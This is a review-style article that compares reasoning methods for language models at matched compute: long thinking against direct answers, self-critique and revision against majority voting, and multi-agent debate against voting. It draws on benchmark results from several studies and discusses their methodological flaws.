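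Models are much easier to mislead about a final result than about an intermediate step. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning about a long multiplication, changed one digit of the product, and gave it to DeepSeek-R1 as its previous thought. The model wrote out an addition that should have produced the right product, then gave the altered one. On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered digit in every scored case, while o3-mini never did. Six problems are too few to rank the models. The contrast with the other experiment makes sense because a model given a false conclusion can copy it without doing the further reasoning that might correct a false intermediate step.

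### Thinking and not thinking at equal budgets

Many current models can write long exploratory reasoning, called thinking, before a solution, or go straight to the solution. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, compared the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. To skip the thinking, they began the model's reply with the ready-made thought "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model still wrote out its solution in steps, so the comparison was between long and short reasoning.

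The model had the same token limit with and without thinking, and was forced to give a final answer when it reached that limit. On problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics contest with a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better single answers on most of the benchmarks. The 28.9% score reflects unfinished reasoning, because the model has learned to explore at length when thinking and the low limit interrupts it before it reaches a solution.

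When the model answered each problem several times and a majority vote chose the final answer, it scored about the same with and without thinking. Without thinking, it scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% and 30.0% with thinking, a difference of one problem in each 30-problem contest. Both scored 77.5% on AMC 2023. Ma and colleagues found a larger advantage for skipping thinking on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. On AIME 2025, it was 53.7% without thinking and 40.0% with it. But a user benefits from this only if something can identify the right answer. A proof checker can do this in formal theorem proving, where repeated attempts without thinking matched the accuracy of thinking while using a quarter of the tokens.

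Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) also compared pass@k at equal token budgets in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but lacks R1's training in long reasoning. The thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well on the MATH-500 benchmark. The thinking models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025, but the models might have seen some of the older problems in training. To avoid this uncertainty, they used puzzles whose size they could control, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

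On small puzzles, models did as well or better without thinking. On medium ones, they did better with thinking, and on the largest they failed in both modes at every token budget. The medium puzzles provide some of the best evidence that long reasoning does not help only by using more tokens. The non-thinking models could use the same number of tokens on many separate attempts, and pass@k counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, yet they still did worse.

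Critics focused on the failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable, because the rules make it impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat for three. He also argued that models cut long lists of moves short, and found in a small test that models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, used only solvable river crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed cases with 100 pairs. But it still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length doesn't fully explain the failures. These objections weaken the claim that reasoning models have a fundamental limit, but they mostly concern the largest puzzles and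 leave the advantage of thinking on medium ones intact.

### Longer reasoning can make answers worse

When a model thinks longer and gets worse, too little compute can't be the reason, so such results are informative even without matched budgets.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted models to keep thinking after they had finished, and found that this could lower their accuracy. With a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel lines of thought gave about 22% higher accuracy than one prolonged line. So once a model has reasoned to a conclusion, starting again can be a better use of tokens than continuing.

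Whether thinking helps newer models also depends on the task. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it had observed from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors changed in the same directions. The paper suggests that errors about cause and effect rose because predicting consequences gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend. This could be because hard questions prompt longer reasoning, but limiting the thinking tokens improved results, which suggests that the length itself did some of the harm.

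Thinking can also fail to correct an error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B treated sources with specious numbers much like sources with plausible ones, whether or not the models thought first.

Thinking also seems to help models little when they judge philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 expert-rated critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and decision theory. Models rated the same critiques, and their error was the share of pairs they put in the wrong order, weighted by the gap between the experts' ratings. Ten comparisons tested a model with and without thinking. Thinking reduced the error in six, raised it in three and made no difference in one, but no change exceeded 0.015, which is within the margin of error. The choice of model mattered far more.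 Errors ranged from 0.080 for GPT-5 to about 0.17 for the weakest models, which did no better than random ratings.

Reasoning may still help with such questions. In the example Cooper and colleagues print, Claude Opus 4 analyses the critique step by step in its answer, so the ordinary mode could also involve written reasoning. They found that worked examples could prompt more thorough analysis and prevent some mistakes. Their best guess is that models learn to think mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't transfer well.

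### Which tasks need the content?

The content of the steps matters most when a problem requires many calculations that depend on one another. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems that needed up to 15 operations, where a program could check every step. They either shuffled some of the tokens in the training solutions or swapped in solutions to other problems, while keeping the final answers correct.

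| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 81.7% for swapped steps comes mostly from short problems. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On the longest problems it did little better than always answering zero, which scores about 15%. So irrelevant text of the right length could not replace the steps on long problems.

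Light shuffling did no harm, even though none of the resulting solutions passed the checker. A solution can fail a strict check and still contain most of the results the model needs. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this explanation. On multiplication and similar tasks, models performed about as well when their written steps contained only numbers and symbols, so they needed the intermediate results but not the sentences around them. For multiplying two five-digit numbers, storing each number in a single special token worked even better than ordinary text.

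This may also explain why mazes gave a different result. The answer to a maze is a list of moves, so a model can build on each move as it writes the answer and has less need to write intermediate results first. The answer to a school problem is a single number, so the model must write any intermediate results it needs before the answer.

Exploratory reasoning also helps on tasks where first attempts often fail. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks, either because they made fewer errors or because they recovered from more of them. When neither kind of model made a detectable error, both were right 96–99% of the time.

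Length or repetition can be enough when a model can nearly solve a problem in one pass, or when a checker can pick out one success among many attempts. In multi-step mathematics and medium-sized puzzles, the content also matters, because later steps have to use correct earlier results. For judging arguments or sources, experiments so far show little benefit from longer thinking of any kind.

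## Does self-critique beat trying again at the same cost?

When a model critiques and rewrites its answer, the answer may improve because the critique identified a mistake, or only because the model worked on the question again. Most experiments have used only one of the two controls described earlier, which are repeated sampling with the same amount of compute and a sham critique. On mathematics, small models did worse with self-critique than with voting. On writing tasks, relevant critiques led to better results than irrelevant ones.

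### How the loops work

Self-Refine alternates critique and revision of a single draft, so three rounds take seven model calls: one draft, three critiques and three revisions. In Mirzaei's test on grade-school maths problems, a seven-billion-parameter model generated 1,374 tokens per question this way, compared with 291 for a single chain of thought.

In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model judges whether its answer is correct after each attempt. If it decides the answer is wrong, it writes a short reflection on what may have gone wrong and tries again with its reflections in the prompt. With up to three retries, this takes at most ten calls, one for the first attempt and three for each retry (verdict, reflection and new attempt).

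The amount of compute Reflexion uses therefore depends on how the model judges its own answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters approved its first answer on all 300 of Mirzaei's questions, so it never reflected. Its accuracy was respectable for the compute used, but only because the method then consisted of a single chain of thought plus a verdict. For this reason, Mirzaei added a forced version that skips the verdict and always reflects and retries three times, which takes seven calls.

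### Early doubts

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) pointed out that some early results for self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. In some experiments, a script compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the correction loop once the model was right. Without this check, asking a model to correct its reasoning often made its answers worse.

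Stopping at the right moment can produce a large gain even without useful critiques. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and a script ends the loop as soon as the answer is right. If each revision made no use of the critique and was a random pick among the untried options, one revision would fix a third of the errors and raise the score to 73.3%. Two would raise it to 86.7%, and three to 100%. As mentioned earlier, Madaan and colleagues found a gain on mathematics only when an outside source could flag wrong answers. That gain is weak evidence for critique for the same reason.

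*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-critique with new attempts on programming problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote programs, explained why the failed ones were wrong and repaired them. The baseline used the same number of samples to write new programs. Self-repair did not always beat the baseline, and it did worst at small sample budgets. It worked better when the initial programs were more varied, which suggests that the quality of a repair depends on the program it starts from.

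### Equal tokens on mathematics

Mirzaei's July 2026 experiment covered three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which made 36 comparisons. He also drew 16 independent answers to every question and used them to calculate how accurate a vote would be for any number of generated tokens. He then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens on average, counting those in critiques and verdicts. No method had access to the correct answers.

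None of the methods was significantly better than voting, and ten of the 36 comparisons were significantly worse. All ten involved a model assessing its own output: four with forced Reflexion, three with Self-Refine and three with best-of-N, where the model picked one of its own eight answers. These results are corrected for multiple tests within each combination of model and benchmark. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The table gives accuracy for the two methods in which the model rewrites its answer.

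| Model and benchmark | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
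| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored the same as a single chain of thought, although it wrote about five or six times as many tokens. Either the revisions changed few answers or they broke as many as they fixed. So Self-Refine mostly lost to voting because its extra compute didn't raise its score, while the same compute used for voting added several points. Forced Reflexion matched the single chain once and fell below it five times, so retrying after a reflection may have done some harm.

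Best-of-N gives a cleaner test of self-assessment, because Mirzaei applied two selection rules to the same eight answers. Taking the most common answer beat letting the model choose by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points for the middle one. For the largest model, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points and could be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the largest model disagreed with the majority less often. When it did disagree and one of the two was right, the model was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages come from very few questions, but the model's choice is better than a vote only if it is right in more than half of such cases.

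A scoring error nearly hid this result. For each best-of-N record, Mirzaei's analysis program took a majority vote over the eight listed answers, as it did for debate, instead of using the answer the model chose. This made best-of-N appear to beat the baseline by 0.3 to 3.2 points. He noticed the mistake when the method's scores matched those of majority voting to the decimal place. After the correction, best-of-N scored below the baseline in every setting.

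A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also affects the MATH-500 results, because it cut off some long solutions before the final answer. This hurts a method that depends on one solution more than a vote among several. With the 7B model, Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 questions that every method had answered. Self-Refine's deficit fell from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant, while best-of-N went from 2.4 points behind to 2.7 ahead. Those questions are easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly the right one. The GSM8K results don't have this problem, and Self-Refine lost significantly there with both the 3B and 7B models.

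The experiment counted only generated tokens, which favoured the self-critique loops because it left out the processing needed to reread drafts and critiques. But the largest model tested had seven billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and larger models may be better at finding their own mistakes. The experiment also used only one short prompt per method and tested only mathematics.

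### Critique from a supervisor

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, April 2026) got a better result for critique with stronger models. A supervisor model labeled each step of a solution as correct, partly correct or wrong, and explained what to fix. A second model, the actor, then rewrote the solution, keeping the steps the supervisor had approved. This could repeat up to four times. In the main tests, both were the same GPT-5.4 model (full size, Mini or Nano), with the supervisor at high reasoning effort and the actor at low. Chen compared this method with a majority vote over five of the actor's answers, and with a version of Reflexion in which the supervisor was given only the final answer.

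| Benchmark | Actor alone | Vote over five | Critique of final answer | Critique of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 (30 maths problems) | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | not reported | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The lead over voting was 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench. Chen counted the supervisor's tokens, but four rounds of critique used about 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as the vote, enough for one or two more votes. That estimate seems to assume that some loops stopped early. Chen reports that critiques were 30–50% shorter than solutions, so five solutions and four critiques would use as many tokens as seven to eight votes.

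An extra vote or two would probably not close the gaps, but the baselines have larger problems. On GPQA, voting scored below a single answer from the same model, and step-level critique beat that single answer by 2.1 points, or about four questions. On LiveCodeBench, voting selected the most frequent program and broke ties at random. Programs for the same task are rarely identical, so unless Chen grouped them by what they do, this was close to picking one at random.

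On AIME, critique raised the actor's score by 63 points and voting raised it by 62. The 88.9% score can't come from a single run on 30 problems, since 26 correct answers would be 86.7% and 27 would be 90.0%. Chen also reported the score for each benchmark at whichever number of rounds did best. With one round, critique scored 87.9% on GPQA and 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, lower than voting on both.

A supervisor can also have abilities that the actor lacks, and the alternative then is to ask the supervisor for the answer. When Gemma 4 31B supervised GPT-OSS 20B on AIME, GPT-OSS's score rose from 11.7% to 70.0%, but Gemma alone scored 89.2%. Chen gives the actor's solo score for 11 pairs, and in five of them the actor scored lower with supervision than alone, even at the best number of rounds.

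Critiquing each step beat critiquing the final answer on all three benchmarks, by 8.5 to 12.1 points. Chen attributes this to the finer detail of the critique. But the step-level supervisor also read the whole solution and wrote more, so the extra information or compute could also explain the gain.

### The critique or the second pass?

A vote can't show whether a critique's content matters, and open-ended writing usually can't be put to a vote. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran a sham test on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that an automatic evaluator scores. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts in every condition and changed only the feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 points.

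| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The critique of this draft | +2.78 |

The same critic wrote the critiques in the last two rows. Shuffling them between drafts kept their style and average length but removed their relevance. Revision with the matching critique scored 1.81 points higher than revision without feedback. Under the earlier formula, this gain splits into 2.23 points for the critique's relevant content and −0.42 for the presence of critique text. An irrelevant critique may do some harm by suggesting changes that don't fit, so general advice is a useful second sham. Revision with the matching critique scored 1.77 points higher than revision with general advice.

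So in this experiment the content of the critique mattered, and a second pass alone explains only about a third of the total gain. But Kim and colleagues had trained the critic to write critiques that this particular model could act on, so it was not an ordinary model commenting on its own work. A critic with 120 billion parameters but without this training produced a gain of 1.49 points, only about half a point more than a second pass with no critique. Kim and colleagues did not test whether writing several drafts and choosing the best would have done better for the same compute.

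More thorough critiques are not always more useful. Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise a martial-arts story using a critique from a model of its own size and, separately, one from a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge rated the larger model's critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33. That critique listed connected changes to the symbolism, climax and dialogue, but Qwen3-8B made only a few of them. It could manage the changes in the smaller model's simpler critique, which were to add a rival character and strengthen the mentor.

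An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), GPT-3 looked for lies in conversations between players of a board game, then revised its suggestions using feedback from GPT-4. Replacing the feedback with the words "No feedback." removed most of the improvement, and feedback written for other examples also did significantly worse than the real feedback. But GPT-4 was the stronger model, so its feedback could have supplied knowledge that GPT-3 lacked.

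In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (August 2026) compared revision with and without a critique. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on meeting planning, news summaries, logic puzzles, program optimisation and story writing. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the results on all five tasks. The average gain over plain revision was about 10 points in meeting planning and 8 in logic puzzles.

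The pipeline with a critic made one extra call, but the extra compute is unlikely to explain gains of this size, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model does about 2% as much arithmetic per token as a 32-billion one. It's less clear whether the content of the critiques was responsible. When the researchers rated a sample of the small critic's comments on logic puzzles, 36% contained misleading advice. They also didn't test a sham critique, so receiving any critique at all might have prompted the reviser to check the draft more carefully. And because they didn't compare revision with repeated sampling, we can't tell from their results whether critique was the best use of the compute.

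*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no benefit from the critique itself. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B gave answers that were both true and informative 61.0% of the time. Criticising and revising the answer raised this to 73.5%, and so did rewriting it without a critique. With 200 questions, the critique could still have helped or hurt by a few points. Chain of thought reached 73.0% in one pass. Having the model explain its answer in a second pass gave only 59.5%, and a different self-critique prompt gave 65.5%.

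In Sun's larger test, which used that different self-critique prompt and all 817 questions, the effect of self-critique depended on the judge. It raised the score by 3.1 points under the original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, but lowered it by 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers. The model could use up to 256 tokens for a revision but only 128 for a first answer, and 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence. The judges disagreed mainly about revisions longer than the original. Among the 382 shorter revisions, neither judge detected a difference. Part of the gain under the original judge may therefore have come from letting the model finish its answer.

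### When the model can see test results

Test results give a model new information, so a repair loop that uses them may improve results because of the tests rather than the model's critique. A fair baseline should also have access to the tests, as the simple retrying baseline of Kapoor and colleagues does.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated the parts of such feedback. The study used three small coding models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. For each pair, the model wrote four more programs under each condition. A task counted as solved if any of the four passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

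| What the model saw besides the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

Showing a model its failed program produced much worse results than letting it start again. Adding facts from the tests offset the loss, and these facts helped significantly more than generic advice in the same format. The test results were therefore useful, but the full repair loop only matched fresh attempts made without them. The loop also used more input text, because İşcan equalized only the number of programs written. He cautions that the similar results do not establish equivalence, and that the advantage of facts over generic advice reversed in a small separate sample.

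A follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested whether lessons from past errors would help models on 40 hard tasks. Models solved 10 with the lessons and 12 with a sham version that had the same form but no relevant content. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and both studies used models far weaker than those programmers normally use.

Sham feedback can also imitate real test feedback more closely than generic advice does. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes such a sham for models that write software tests. After each round, the model receives feedback on which of its tests caught which deliberately planted faults. The sham keeps the same template and number of detected faults but randomly reassigns the test inputs and fault labels, so any advantage of the real feedback must come from its accuracy.

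Experimental data can be useful without making repeated reflection useful. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model used results from 36 assays to adjust a predictive model and choose what to measure next. When the language model did both, it ranked candidates no better than random adjustments did (a difference of −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale, 95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). It also did not detectably beat a language model that made its choices in a single call. But when the language model only adjusted the predictive model, and measurements were chosen at random, the ranking improved by 0.043 over no adjustments.

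### When is checking easier than answering?

The case for self-critique depends on a model being able to detect mistakes it could not avoid making. This is plausible when checking takes much less work than answering. Finding a schedule that satisfies ten people's constraints may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished schedule only requires comparing it with each person's constraints. However, a model that gets a date wrong when answering from memory will probably get it wrong again when checking from memory. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may be able to check each line of algebra but have to solve the problem again to detect that the approach was wrong.

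Even a good checker can lower accuracy if it raises false alarms. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, f the chance that the loop fixes a wrong draft, and h the chance that it breaks a correct one. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)f - ph$$

Suppose the loop fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 10% of correct ones. If 60% of drafts are correct, it fixes 12 in every hundred and breaks 6, so accuracy rises by 6 points. That is slightly more than the 4.8 points gained from a three-vote majority in the earlier example, which also takes three calls. If 90% of drafts are correct, the same loop fixes 3 and breaks 9, so accuracy falls by 6 points. To avoid lowering accuracy in that case, the loop has to be at least nine times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a correct one.

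The formula predicts that self-critique will do the most harm where a model is already reliable, unless the model also gets better at leaving correct answers alone. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports this pattern for ChatGPT. When the prompt gave no hint about whether an answer was right, reflection improved results on TruthfulQA but lowered them on HotpotQA. Reflection did harm more often on questions the model reliably answered correctly before reflecting.

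The formula also explains why correct labels and reliable tests help so much. If the loop revises only wrong drafts, h is zero and accuracy can't fall, even if the critiques are poor.

A loop can also fail at the revision stage. In experiments by Yang, Harris and colleagues, 12 of 30 pipelines with different sizes of reviser produced results worse than the original draft. They examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made a good draft worse, and in 41 of them the critique was not misleading. In those 41 cases, the reviser had changed correct parts of the draft in response to reasonable advice.

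Training can improve a model's checking. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained to verify its own answers beat majority voting. At about the same size, Mirzaei's untrained model only matched majority voting. A critic trained by Kim and colleagues also helped more than an untrained one 15 times its size. So poor self-critique in an untrained model doesn't show that critique can't work.

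Checking should be especially useful when the model has the evidence in its input. If a reviewer alleges that a study used its test data to select a model, for example, finding the relevant passage may settle the matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, tested this on reviews of scientific papers. Their system first checks every criticism in a draft review against the paper, then keeps, narrows or removes it, and only then looks for problems the draft missed. The control repeated an existing review method, E3, until it had used almost the same number of calls and generated tokens as their system.

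| System | Calls per paper | Tokens written | Reviews with an unjustified major criticism | Reviews missing a major problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 8,900 | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| E3 with extra compute | 23.7 | 24,900 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Checking and revising | 23.5 | 24,700 | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Extra compute without checking produced longer reviews and slightly more unjustified criticism. With almost the same compute, checking cut unjustified criticism by more than half, and the system missed no more problems. When Zhang and colleagues removed the checking step from their system, the rate of unjustified criticism rose from 8.1% to 14.2%, so that step accounts for most of the difference. They also inserted known errors into some papers. Their system made false criticisms of only 3.3% of the clean versions, compared with 10.8% for the control. It still found 95.8% of the inserted errors,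 close to the control's 96.7%, so it had not become more accurate simply by criticising less.

This is good evidence that a critique step can improve results more than spending the same compute on more generation, though the critique step was not compared with a vote among several reviews. The judges were all versions of GPT-5.6, so they may share errors. They agreed only moderately on which criticisms were major, but three quarters of the reduction came from criticisms on which the two main judges agreed.

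## Does debate among models beat a vote or one longer chain of thought?

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model each answer the question, then read and criticize one another's answers. The same compute could instead produce more independent answers to vote on, or one longer chain of thought. Debate among copies of one model has rarely beaten either alternative when both use equal compute. The main exception is a 2026 study of a 70-billion-parameter model, in which debate did slightly better than voting and a related method did better still.

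### The original results

Du and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5, mostly with three agents that each answered once and revised once. On three reasoning tasks, they compared debate with a single answer, a single answer revised after reflection, and a majority vote among three agents. The chess column gives a chess engine's rating of the suggested moves.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths | Chess |
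|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 91.4 |
| One answer with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% | 102.1 |
| Vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | 102.2 |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 122.9 |

Debate used six answers and the vote only three, and the debating models also had more to read. On grade-school maths, debate led by four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. Its lead of nearly 13 points on arithmetic is harder to explain by the three extra answers, because a vote among three answers had scored only two points higher than a single answer.

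Du and colleagues did not test a vote on factual tasks because, they said, the responses were hard to compare. That is true of the biographies they asked for, but not of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, where a vote would have been easy to add. On 100 MMLU questions, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer scored 63.9%.

They also found debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote among the opening answers could not have achieved. But sampling a few more answers might also have produced the right one. Other debates ended with all the agents confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

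### Voting with as many answers

Huang and colleagues, who questioned self-correction in 2023, also compared debate with voting on grade-school maths. Debate did no better when both methods used the same number of answers, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). Smit and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers to medical questions.

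Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five published debate methods, including the original one, on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each method used about six calls per question. Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the two most successful methods were significantly better than a single chain of thought in five, and significantly worse in 15 and 17 respectively.

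Debate did less well against voting. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where answers could be put to a vote. On the other two, the best debate method led by about two points. Voting also made better use of extra tokens.

However, the comparison with chain-of-thought was partly unfair to debate. The baseline prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the prompts for two of the debate methods, including the original one, did not. On MMLU, the instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 65.3% to 80.7%, while the original debate method scored 74.7% without it. Zhang and colleagues report that debates also improved with the instruction, so some of debate's apparent weakness came from its prompt.

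### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*. Their model works like Pólya's urn, a classic probability puzzle. Each agent has an urn of balls labelled with possible answers, and it answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it saw, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Each agent then adds three right balls and two wrong ones, which makes six right balls out of ten, or 60% again. If four answers happen to be right, the agents' chance of being right next time rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. These ups and downs cancel out on average. With S balls in the urn, N answers seen and a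 probability p of being right,

$$E[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{pS + pN}{S + N} = p$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. More rounds of debate make the agents more alike but, on average, no more accurate.

Voting can turn a small advantage into a large one. If there are K possible answers, and the right one is more likely than the next by a margin Δ, then for N greater than K/Δ² independent votes

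$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} \, - \, 1)^2}$$

The bound is loose, and in the example with two answers it applies only when there are more than 50 votes. But the formula from the earlier worked example gives exact figures for small groups, such as 68.3% for five votes.

Debate can make a vote less accurate in this model. After one round, all five agents have the same mixture of balls, so an unlucky round makes all of them more likely to be wrong. A majority vote on their updated answers is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less than before the debate, although each agent is still right 60% of the time.

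The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agents each agent hears from are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which is reasonable for copies of one model. The second is that agents only count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. Defenders of debate would reject the second assumption, since the point of debating is that a good argument can persuade the majority. The theorem therefore describes what happens when agents only count answers, and doesn't prove that debate is useless.

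The experiments fit the model fairly well. Choi and colleagues tested three forms of debate among five agents on seven benchmarks, and the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks.

| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote on the opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

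The vote used only the five opening answers, so this was a dismantling test rather than a matched-compute comparison. Debate scored lower even though it used more compute. For Qwen, though, the whole gap came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With GPT-3.5, debate had looked very good on arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, mostly by keeping the debate from losing the accuracy gained by voting. The new average was still just short of the vote's.

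### What a good critique adds

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the model to agents that evaluate arguments. Besides adding a ball for each answer it sees, an agent adds some according to its own critique of the discussion. If the critique is no better informed than the agent already was, nothing changes. If it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent did, the agent's accuracy rises:

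$$E[p_{\text{next}}] = p + \frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

C is the total number of balls added in the round, and δ is how many more balls the critique adds to the right answer than a split according to the agent's existing beliefs would.

In the example, suppose each agent adds two balls for its critique. Splitting them in proportion to its existing beliefs would put 1.2 balls on the right answer. If the critique instead puts 1.6 there on average, δ is 0.4 and the chance of being right rises from 60% to 63.3%. An equally good critique in the next round adds only 2.1 percentage points, because each new ball matters less in a fuller urn. The agents' answers also become more correlated, which makes a vote among them less valuable. Debate should therefore help most in the first round or two, and may do harm if it continues.

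Liu and colleagues trained models to choose between their own conflicting solutions and found that debate improved results on competition mathematics. A debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B with ordinary training scored 0.6 points below a vote on their opening answers. With the new training, debate scored 4.9 points above the vote.

But the debate used ten answers and the vote used only five. On AIME 2024, the newly trained model scored 33.3% with a vote among five answers, 37.9% with a debate, and 43.4% with a vote among 32. A vote among ten would score somewhere between 33.3% and 43.4%, so we can't tell whether the debate would beat it.

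### Three tests from 2026

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) isolated the effect of exchanging answers. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice, then voted. In the debate group, each copy read the answers and shortened explanations of the other nine. In a second group, each copy revised alone, with the same instructions but only its own previous answer. A third group read explanations of unrelated problems as a sham exchange. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult MMLU subjects.

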